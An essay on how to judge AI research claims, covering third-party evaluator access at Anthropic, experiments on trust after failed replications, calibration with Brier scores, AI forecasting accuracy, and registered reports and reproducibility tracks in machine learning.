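Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that evaluators never raise false alarms. If an outside evaluator would notice one danger in ten and always report it, its silence lowers the chance to about 9%. If an inside evaluator would notice eight in ten but report only half of those it noticed, its silence lowers the chance to about 6%. If it would report 95% of those it noticed, its silence lowers the chance to less than 3%. Access therefore helps a lot even when independence is imperfect, but an insider who never reported a danger would be less useful than the outsider.

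METR's record suggests that its *b* is fairly high, at least for moderate criticism. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion and that another was far from adequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. None of these reviews tested what would happen if METR wanted to announce that a model was too dangerous to release.

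Giving METR more access also left the public with less to check. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's lightweight October review. METR saw much more for its November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right with OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

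These disclosures let readers judge how much a conclusion depends on trust, although they can't replace the missing evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator who can rerun a test doesn't have to trust the first one. Even evaluators with access may not be able to settle the question. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

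## What does public criticism do to trust in AI claims?

METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report, but most people judge claims about AI with far less information, and a public critique may be the only check they see. It can change how much they trust the claim, its author, the company behind it, or AI research as a whole, and it may affect each differently. When Thomas Bloom pointed out that GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions were existing ones, readers had strong reason to stop believing Kevin Weil's post and some reason to be careful with OpenAI's next announcement, but little reason to doubt another company's benchmark score.

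When people's trust is calibrated, about 70% of the claims they consider 70% likely turn out to be true. By this standard, a loss of trust isn't always harmful. If people believe 90% of a field's results but only half hold up, they should believe fewer of them.

Most of the experiments on this question come from psychology, where many well-known findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies. None of the experiments described here used an AI claim, measured trust in a company, or tested whether seeing one AI claim debunked changes belief in the next, so applying their results to AI is an extrapolation.

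### The result and the researcher

In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults about a fictional Researcher X, who had published an interesting result. People rated X's ability, X's ethics and the chance that the result was true, then rated all three again after hearing what happened next. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations (*d*).

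| What happened next | X's ability | X's ethics | Truth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | Fell |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | Fell |
| X moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

X's reputation could rise while belief in the result fell. People thought somewhat less of X when someone else failed to replicate the result, especially if X criticized the replication. But they thought better of X than at the start if X agreed that the result might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why the two results differed. In smaller samples, 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though the researchers were more forgiving of someone who simply moved on.

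A failed replication appears to damage a researcher's reputation much more in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 266 adults read a news story in which a psychologist's best-known experiment had either replicated or failed to replicate. Those who read about the failure rated the psychologist lower on competence (*d* = 0.98), integrity (0.91) and likability (0.57). Among 252 students, the gaps were 0.66, 0.91 and 0.58. The psychologist's gender made no difference.

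Some of the contrast between the two studies arises because Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues compared failure with success and had no neutral group, so their gaps include any gain from success as well as any loss from failure. Still, a gap of 0.91 in perceived integrity is hard to justify when a replication can fail for innocent reasons, such as chance or a change in the setting. Readers seem to treat a wrong result as a sign of dishonesty. If they do the same with AI, an honest mistake in a benchmark could reduce trust in the researchers about as much as cheating would.

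### Admitting the error

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent lab had failed to replicate a finding. Some pictured a finding of their own that they were proud of, and others pictured a prominent finding by someone else. In the scenario, the original scientist then either posted that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or stood by the finding. Participants rated the damage they expected to the scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means more damage. The average rating was 2.87 when the finding was their own and 2.24 when it was someone else's, a difference of about one standard deviation.

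Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. That is plausible, but the two groups answered different questions. People judging their own case said what "other scientists would" think, while people judging someone else's case said what they themselves thought. Scientists may therefore have predicted their colleagues' harshness correctly but overestimated their own fairness.

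The result on admitting error doesn't have this problem. Among the scientists who judged someone else, those who read an admission gave better ratings than those who read a refusal. The averages were 2.09 and 2.38, where lower is better, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The sample was mostly psychologists, many recruited through Twitter, and they may have liked admissions more than most scientists do. The experiment also had no condition in which the scientist said nothing, so it can't show whether admitting error helps or refusing hurts.

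*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) included that condition. In the second of its two studies, German speakers read an interview with an invented psychologist who discussed an earlier finding. The table gives the average ratings from 288 of them, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Rating | Calls the finding definite | Expresses no view | Admits doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
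| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The study found no significant difference between admitting doubts and expressing no view (the last two columns). The psychologist lost trust by claiming certainty. Silence may look more like evasion after a public critique, but the study didn't test that, because nobody had criticized the psychologist before the interview.

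Plans to adopt reforms did raise trust. In the other half of the study, 322 people read about a psychologist who would adopt current reforms, such as publishing data, who would not, or who hadn't decided. Ratings of the credibility of future research were 4.31 for the psychologist who planned to adopt the reforms, 3.76 for the undecided one and 3.46 for the one who refused.

But people gave this credit for a promise. In the first study, with 337 participants, a psychologist who intended to adopt "some" reforms did as well as one who intended to adopt "many". Ebersole and colleagues similarly found that when X responded to a failed replication with a new study, belief in the original result rose slightly above its starting level, although nobody had heard what the new study found.

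If people judge AI companies the same way, a company that answers a critique by promising a better test will gain some trust even if it never runs the test. But readers may be more suspicious of a company with a product to sell than of a psychologist, and the promise would then earn less trust. A published correction is better evidence than a promise. Three *Sophia* authors later helped to show that their own comparison had used a weak baseline, which is roughly what earned X the largest gain in ethics in the table.

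### Do reforms restore trust in a field?

Reports of many failures at once lower trust in the whole field, and it is less clear what raises it again. *Public Trust in Psychology in Light of the Replication Crisis* (Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, 2019) reports five preregistered studies with 1,451 people in total. Learning that few findings replicate reduced people's trust in psychology. Telling them about open science, hidden differences between studies that could explain the failures, or improved replication rates did not restore it.

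*The replicability crisis and people's self-reported trust in psychological science* (Anvari and Lakens, 2019) described an experiment in which news of reforms backfired. According to Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues, people who read about the reforms trusted future psychological research less. Altenmüller and colleagues list some possible explanations. The reforms may have seemed too weak, or people may have been unpleasantly surprised that psychologists hadn't already adopted them. The text about reforms also began with the failed replications, which could have lowered trust by itself.

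Short texts may explain too little to raise trust. *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* reports a preregistered experiment with 390 people in which a comprehensive video did raise trust in psychologists and their current research. Length can't be the whole answer, because Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues also cite a study in which an hour-long lecture on the replication crisis lowered students' trust, even though it covered the innocent reasons for failed replications. The lecture was about the problem, while the video also covered the remedies.

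Altenmüller and colleagues found a benefit from reform where Anvari and Lakens found harm, possibly because a single researcher who adopts a reform looks better than colleagues who haven't, while a whole field that adopts one also reveals that it used to work without it. News that Arena now waits for fresh votes before it confirms a model's score could raise trust among readers who already knew that it hadn't done so before, and lower it among those who didn't know.

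Researchers have also tested whether one reform, preregistration, increases trust by itself. Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report the one that worked. Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, asked academics how much they trusted the results of an invented caffeine study. A pilot had strongly supported an increase in trust, but the full experiment was inconclusive. Of the 654 academics who completed it, 68% failed checks on whether they had taken in the details, which left 209.

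Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, first explained the methodological terms to participants and required them to pass a comprehension test. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, their confidence in memory research that a lawyer had cited in a fictional trial. Preregistration made no difference to the general public (60.45 with it, 60.44 without) and no clear difference to people with doctorates (57.91 with it, 55.04 without). Increasing the cited study's sample from about ten participants to about 1,000 raised confidence by 16 points among the public and 27 points among people with doctorates.

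Replication had a smaller effect, and only on people with research training. Those with doctorates rated a replication 62 points and a first study 57, while the public rated the two about the same. If this carries over to AI, telling the public that a second lab has confirmed a benchmark score may do little to raise their confidence in it.

Other experiments have had more success at raising trust. Wiechert and colleagues cite two in which Germans trusted science more when researchers shared their materials, data and code. In a third they cite, badges for open practices impressed students and academics more than the public.

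It isn't obvious that people should trust preregistered work more. Wiechert and colleagues note that preregistered studies in psychology don't necessarily replicate better, and a vague plan offers little protection. A reader who ignores the preregistration label may be better calibrated than one who finds it reassuring. Most of these experiments treat higher trust as the goal, and none compared people's trust with the share of findings that were true.

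### Why blanket distrust isn't calibration

The Brier score makes that comparison. It is the average squared gap between a belief and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better:

score = average of (belief − outcome)²

Suppose seven out of ten AI claims are true. This number is invented because nobody has measured the real share. The table shows how different readers would score.

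| What the reader believes | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every claim has a 90% chance of being true | 0.25 |
| Every claim has a 70% chance | 0.21 |
| Every claim has a 30% chance | 0.37 |
| 70% for the seven true claims, 20% for the three false ones | 0.08 |
| 90% for the true claims, 20% for the false ones | 0.02 |

The reader who distrusts everything does worst, and worse than one who believes nearly everything. For anyone who gives every claim the same chance *p* when a share *r* of them is true, the score is

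*r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)²

The first term, 0.21 here, is the penalty for not telling claims apart, and being more suspicious of all claims does not reduce it. The second is the penalty for being too trusting or too suspicious on average.

Suppose a reader gave all ten claims a 70% chance of being true, and critics then correctly debunk the three false ones. If the reader lowers only those three to 20%, the score improves from 0.21 to 0.08. If the reader instead decides that AI claims are mostly hype and lowers all ten to 30%, the score worsens to 0.37, even though the critics were just as accurate.

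Blanket distrust would make sense if most claims were false. If only three claims in ten were true, a reader who gave every claim a 30% chance of being true would get a Brier score of 0.21, while one who gave every claim a 90% chance would get 0.57 (lower is better). But readers can't work out the share of true claims from a feed of debunkings, because critics rarely post about the claims that held up.

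Psychologists have had a similar problem: as a group they could tell which findings were likely to replicate, but many also doubted sound ones. Before a project replicated 21 social science experiments, researchers predicted which ones would hold up, and their combined predictions correlated well with the outcomes (0.76), according to Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues. Yet *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* reports that, on average, 43% of psychologists thought a finding was at least as likely to fail as to replicate, and that this doubt extended to findings that did replicate.

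### Eighteen months of forecasts

People who assume that AI claims are mostly hype would have underestimated recent progress, though they are likely to think that too much caution is safe. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dated 24 October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that events they had expected within six months took six to 18 months.

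| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
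| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. The maths forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, and it was wrong by about 28 years.

"Almost everyone" needs some qualification. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, as Todd acknowledges. Several of the misses share a cause, because a general speed-up in AI raises every benchmark score at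 once. They therefore amount to fewer separate mistakes than the table lists.

Some bold forecasts did overshoot. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. It is too early to score all of the company leaders' predictions, because some extend beyond Todd's 18 months. For example, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei's forecast of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

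How optimistic the leaders look also depends on how their predictions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August, and only one had come true on time. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions. It also counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. Readers would have done better to expect the leaders' predictions to come true late than to ignore them.

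Todd's result is compatible with everything the critics got right, because a claim about an existing model can be overstated even when forecasts for later models are too low. Suppose a company reports that its model solves 60% of a set of tasks, and a critic shows that leaked answers had raised the score from 50%. Readers then expect 55% from next year's model, which gets 80% on a clean test. The critic was right that the company overstated its result, but readers still expected too little from the next model. Something similar happened in mathematics, where the ten Erdős solutions were already known, but AI systems found new ones within months.

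A critic who is right about one claim can still misjudge the trend. Todd writes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in maths, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Three months later Marcus was among the critics of OpenAI's Erdős posts, which were misleading. Luu gives another example of excessive distrust in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. Because that prediction was about a business, its failure is only weak evidence against his criticisms of AI models.

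None of this shows that critics caused the low forecasts. Todd didn't measure what forecasters had read, and gives other reasons for underestimating progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Early on, scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks tiny.

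The differences between groups don't suggest that criticism caused the pessimism either. AI experts presumably see more technical criticism than the public does, yet their forecasts were less pessimistic. But they also know more about AI, which could hide any effect of the criticism. The researchers who forecast a major mathematical result for 2054 did so ten months before the Erdős episode, so that correction can't have influenced them.

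An experiment could settle whether public criticism improves calibration or only spreads suspicion. Researchers could give some randomly chosen forecasters accurate debunkings of AI claims, then ask all the forecasters to predict next year's benchmark scores and judge a new mix of true and false claims. If criticism improves calibration, those who read the debunkings should be better at spotting the false claims without lowering their predictions too far. If it only spreads suspicion, they should trust the true claims less too.

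## Would registered reports work for AI research?

Critics usually see an AI result after the experiment is over, when the authors can no longer improve the design and have a reason to defend it. With registered reports, reviewers assess the design before the experiment starts. The format became established in psychology and neuroscience, but AI researchers have tried it only on a small scale.

### Accepting a paper before its results exist

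A registered report is reviewed twice. In stage one, the authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan, but no results. If the reviewers think the question matters and the methods could answer it, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results are, provided the authors follow the plan. This is called in-principle acceptance. The authors then run the study. In stage two, reviewers check only that the authors did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 295 journals had adopted the format by June 2021.

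Preregistration is a weaker commitment than a registered report, and it had no clear effect on trust in the experiments described earlier. The plan is time-stamped, but usually nobody reviews it and no journal promises to publish the results. Readers can compare the finished paper with the plan, but if the results are disappointing, the author can still abandon the paper and a journal can still reject it. AI researchers often use the two terms loosely. At the NeurIPS "pre-registration" workshops, reviewers accepted proposals before the experiments were run, so the workshops were trials of registered reports.

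Early review could prevent some of the disputes that now take place in public. For example, a stage-one reviewer could have noticed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* before any model attempted them. But that check takes time, which reviewers at AI conferences rarely have.

### What psychologists found

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

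A rate of 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Suppose that a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, that a study detects a true effect with probability *w* (its statistical power), and that it reports a false one 5% of the time. The share of positive results should then be

*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

Psychologists often aim for a statistical power of 80%. With that power, even a field that tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time. If published papers report a higher rate, something must be filtering the results or changing them.

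The size of the gap is harder to explain. Suppose psychologists get positive results 44% of the time when nobody filters the results. If unpublished negative results alone raised that rate to 96%, only about one negative result in 30 could be published. Some researchers probably also turn negative results into positive ones by trying several analyses. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce one or both of these problems.

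But authors chose which format to use, so other differences could explain part of the gap. A researcher with a risky hypothesis has more to gain from guaranteed publication. Psychologists also use registered reports to replicate findings they already doubt, which should produce more negative results however well the format works.

In the second study, Soderberg and colleagues measured quality by asking 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. Each reviewer read the introduction and methods of a paper's last study and rated them before seeing the results. On average, the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. It was slight for novelty, and uncertain enough that the comparison papers might be a little more novel.

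About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which makes it less likely that the registered reports simply came from more careful researchers. But authors may choose to register their best-planned projects. The Center for Open Science, whose staff helped lead the study, also promotes the format. The Center acknowledges that papers were not randomly assigned to a format, and Nosek and colleagues' *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022) set out a trial that would assign them randomly.

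Neither study shows that authors stick to their plans. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, write that deviations are very common even when researchers have specified their analysis in detail. Stage two review is supposed to catch these, so the format depends on reviewers who closely compare the finished paper with the plan.

### Trials in machine learning and software engineering

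Machine learning researchers first tried the format in a small computer vision trial in 2019. A larger pilot followed at NeurIPS in 2020. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* explains that the organizers thought reviewers rewarded high benchmark scores too much and researchers wasted time repeating unpublished failures. The resulting volume, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 completed papers. The main conference received more than 400 times as many submissions that year.

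*Pre-registration in a nutshell* lists the ten proposals accepted for the 2021 workshop and gives the timetable. Authors submitted up to five pages by 19 September, heard the decision on 22 October, and had until the following spring to send in their results. The second review checked that they had made a good-faith attempt at the proposed experiments. The results volume was published with a *Preface* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022). Four of the ten proposals had an author who had published in the 2020 volume. Perhaps people who tried the format liked it, or perhaps few others were interested. The workshops showed that AI researchers can finish a registered study within a year, but they didn't test whether the results were more reliable than usual.

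Software engineering, a neighbouring field, has gone further. *Registered Reports in Software Engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023) traces the format there to a 2020 conference on mining software repositories, and says three conferences had established it by the time of writing. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (Bett, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) names four, including ICSE, one of the field's main conferences. Typically, the conference reviews the plan and a journal takes the finished paper, an arrangement that can be fragile. ICSME's *Call for Registrations* for 2026 said that its track would continue but that the agreement with the journal was still being finalized.

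In *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, Massacci and Mbaka (2026) complain that registered reports are never main-track papers and sometimes don't appear in the proceedings. They would abolish the standard conference paper. Instead, researchers would publish a proposal one year, and anyone could publish a short report of the results the next. Massacci and Mbaka say they would bet money that most proposals will fail when someone other than the proposer tests them. Their survey quotes show that many software engineers are frustrated with the current system, but don't show whether they would accept the proposed one.

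Opening the second step to everyone would address the worry that a researcher could claim an idea by registering it and then never do the work. But *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) points out that a laboratory with more computers could then finish the experiments before the people who proposed them.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) tested preregistration without a journal's promise to publish, using a two-part form they describe in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. Before training a model, researchers write down what they want to predict, which data they will use and how they will measure success. After training, but before the final test, they record the model's details and any changes to the plan.

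Their example of the problem comes from earlier research on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right nearly 100% of the time. But few posts get that many, so always guessing "no" would also have been right almost every time. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both versions would be tempted to publish the first result.

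Hofman and colleagues then watched six doctoral students use the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to a choice instead of listing options. One later preferred a different way of filling in missing answers but stuck to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the final score was disappointing, three of the six described steps that involved reusing the test data, which would make any new score misleadingly optimistic unless they reported the reuse. Five of the six saw clear value in the form. Six students in 90-minute sessions can't show how well the form works in real research, but their answers suggest that a form alone won't stop people from reusing test data.

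### A registered test of a new model

Suppose a company says its new model fixes 70% of real software bugs on the first try, and an independent team wants to check that claim. The team could submit a plan like this one for stage-one review.

| Decision | Example | Fault it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 bugs that developers fixed after the model's release, with later code history removed | Leaked answers |
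| Model version | The exact version on public sale, with its settings | Testing a special version that customers can't get |
| Prompt | One prompt, written using 50 separate practice bugs | Trying many prompts and reporting the best |
| Attempts per task | One, with a two-hour limit | Retrying until an answer passes |
| Grader | Tests that two programmers have checked, run by a published program | Lenient self-grading, or tests that reject working fixes |
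| Exclusions | Only bugs whose official fix fails the tests, removed before any model runs | Dropping tasks because the model failed them |
| Comparison | The company's previous model, with the same limits and equal effort on its prompt | A weak baseline |
| Result that counts against the claim | Fewer than 330 bugs fixed | Redefining success afterwards |

The last row needs a calculation. A model that truly fixes 70% of such bugs would fix 350 out of 500 on average, with a standard deviation of

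√(500 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 10.2

A score below 330 is therefore about two standard deviations below the expected score, and would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If the model's true rate is 60%, it will score below 330 more than 99% of the time, and if the rate is 65%, about two-thirds of the time.

Stage-one reviewers can use these numbers to judge whether the test is big enough. With only 100 bugs, the equivalent cut-off would be 61, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fall below it only about half the time. A reviewer could ask for more bugs before the team spends any money on the test. The calculation treats the bugs as independent, but bugs from the same project tend to be alike, so the team should also use many projects.

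The company could also comment on the plan. If it objected that the prompt was clumsy or the time limit too short, the team could fix the problem before running the test. Davis-Stober and colleagues see this as an advantage of registered reports, because opponents who have agreed to a test beforehand have less freedom to dismiss its result. Disputes over AI capabilities are often about whether the test was fair, so this advantage may matter more in AI than the guarantee of publication.

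The plan can't prevent every overstatement. A company could still describe a good score as "replacing engineers", even though fixing isolated bugs is only part of an engineer's job.

### Speed, exploration and secrecy

Stage-one review at a journal often takes several months, and AI models don't stay current for long. By the time reviewers approved a plan to test a leading model, few people might care about the answer.

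The team could register a rule for choosing models instead of naming them in advance. For example, it could test the newest model that each of three companies sells on the day testing begins. It could also use the same approved plan for every later model, so that the months of review happen only once. But developers can train their models for a test they know about, so the team would have to collect new bugs each time. Review can also be much faster than at a typical journal, as the NeurIPS workshop reviewed its proposals in less than five weeks.

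A more serious difficulty is that AI experiments are often quick to run. A researcher can run a benchmark in an afternoon, see a good score, and then register a "prediction" of that score. Hofman and colleagues' form includes a question about whether the researcher has already used the test data, but it only helps if the researcher answers honestly. Stronger safeguards are to test on tasks created after the plan is registered, or to have an outside organization hold the test data until reviewers have accepted the plan.

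Much AI research also has no hypothesis to register. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a study of a language model trained on many languages. The researchers found that what it learned in one language carried over best to languages with similar structures, and they could hardly have known in advance which comparisons would be interesting. If reviewers came to prefer registered work, researchers might do less exploratory work like this.

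The usual reply is to label such work exploratory and leave it out of the scheme. ESEM, a software engineering conference, accepted both exploratory and confirmatory plans in 2022, but according to the calls for such tracks, it is hard to promise publication for an exploratory study before anyone has seen the findings. Labelling exploratory work and leaving it out seems the right compromise, because many faults in AI papers come from presenting an exploration as a test, and a label would at least tell readers which they are reading.

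Søgaard and colleagues raise another problem common in AI. One good result can show that a technique helps in some setting, but showing that it never helps would require testing it on every model and dataset. A registered report can't remove that difficulty, but it can get a narrower finding published, such as that the technique didn't help on four named datasets. That would still save other researchers from repeating the work.

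Companies may refuse to show outsiders their plans, but a plan for testing a model doesn't have to reveal how the company trained it. Preregistration sites also let authors keep a time-stamped plan private until they are ready to release it. However, a company could then file ten private plans and reveal only the one that worked, much as it can with private variants on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the site would have to publish at least the number of plans each company has filed.

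Incentives are probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy. A company gains little from promising to publish a score even if it is bad, so outside evaluators are more likely than companies to use registered reports. The organizations now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their plans before each evaluation. Readers would then know which results to expect and could ask about any that never appeared.

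### Where the format fits best

Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only where a wrong result could do serious harm, as with systems that support medical or legal decisions. They add that it might suit the training of very large models, because a badly designed run wastes so much money and energy. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) had argued for registered reports in natural language processing more broadly. The narrower proposal is easier to defend because it would need fewer stage-one reviews, and reviewers have little time to spare.

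Trials with human participants are probably the best fit. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps novices plan dangerous laboratory work. They randomly assign 100 people to use the model and 100 others to use only a search engine. Søgaard and colleagues note that clinical trials have an obvious deadline for registration, just before the first participant is assigned to a treatment. The same deadline would work here. The researchers also couldn't quickly run the whole experiment in secret before registering it, and an ethics board will often want to see a plan anyway.

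Such a trial gives researchers many results to choose from, including speed, accuracy, completeness and the number of serious mistakes. If the model makes no difference and the researchers test *k* independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^*k*

If a study tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Choosing one main outcome in advance brings that chance back to 5% for the main result. It also prevents a company that wants a reassuring answer from reporting only the outcomes that showed no effect.

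The model may still be out of date when the trial ends, which matters more if the trial finds that it didn't help novices, because a newer model might. If the old model gave novices real help, a newer one probably does too, unless its developer has added safeguards.

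## What do replication and refutation tracks add?

Registered reports can catch faults in a study before it runs, but nearly all AI papers are published without that check. Researchers get little credit for testing a paper after publication, and no major AI conference had an official track for such work until NeurIPS opened one for reproductions and replications this year. Some researchers have also proposed a track for refutations, or badges attached to the original papers.

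### From a class exercise to a conference track

The computer scientist Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR in 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. A course at the University of Amsterdam built its whole curriculum around the challenge, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the blog post that announced the new track.

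Reproductions don't propose new methods or set record scores, so reviewers rarely reward them. The challenge's organizers tried to compensate by finding more prestigious places to publish them. They began with ReScience, a journal for reproductions in any computational science, and in 2023 moved to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which reviews papers openly and year-round. Participants also presented posters at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, and the challenge held its own conference at Princeton in 2025. The 2026 edition is the first held as an official track of a major machine learning conference.

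Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors first submit their study to TMLR. If TMLR accepts it, the MLRC committee does a "light compatibility review", mainly to confirm that the paper is about reproducibility. The authors then present it in Sydney, one of three cities hosting NeurIPS this December. The paper is part of TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's.

Review at TMLR gives authors time to respond to experts and improve the study, which conference deadlines often don't allow. It also takes longer. Authors needed TMLR's decision by 30 September to present on 10 December, and some had been eligible to submit since June 2025. But TMLR publishes papers as it accepts them, so readers don't have to wait for the conference.

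NeurIPS welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures to replicate, but only for papers that leading conferences and journals have published since 2025. This limit keeps the checks current but excludes older errors that people still build on, such as the problems with Doc2Vec (2014) and the misused formula in OpenAI's 2020 paper.

### The sixteen papers of 2026

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, while NeurIPS (2026) is featuring 88 papers in its separate Journal Track, 64 of them from TMLR. Most of the 16 MLRC papers re-examine one earlier paper each. Two study the same paper on interpreting bilinear MLPs, a type of neural network, and two others study FACTER, a method for making AI systems fairer. A second attempt is useful because the first team may have made a mistake, but the two FACTER studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

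Even if all 16 had tested different papers from NeurIPS 2025, they would have covered 0.3% of that year's 5,290 main-track papers.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used AI to check far more work in the Best Paper award winner, *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They randomly sampled 100 experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. An AI agent compared each paper's claims with its released code, and a second pass tried to refute the agent's findings. The agent could not retrieve code for 13 papers. In the other 87, it found 609 discrepancies and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It found code that produced every traced result in only 8% of papers.

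Eleven machine learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings. They considered 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. That is a very good record, but it doesn't measure how many problems the agent missed. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between a paper's description and its code, which make a result hard to check but don't show that it is wrong.

One of two Outstanding Paper awards went to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch. Min-p is a rule for choosing each word a language model writes. It discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. ICLR had selected the original min-p paper for a talk in 2025, which few papers receive. The critique appears to be the sample submission that Schaeffer and colleagues released alongside their proposal for a refutation track. In it, they reanalysed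 the original paper's evidence, ran more experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence didn't support its central claim.

So a refutation can get into the reproducibility track and win a prize there. But this one first appeared in mid-2025 and won't be presented until about a year and a half later.

### When the numbers reproduce but the conclusion is disputed

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They chose the name because "reproducibility" doesn't cover many of the disputes they care about, such as those over studies that are technically correct but mislead people about what the findings mean.

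Schaeffer and colleagues' main recent example is the model-collapse dispute, in which several of them were the critics. The warnings of model collapse rested on experiments in which each model learned only from the previous model's output. They compare this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on text from GPT-4.

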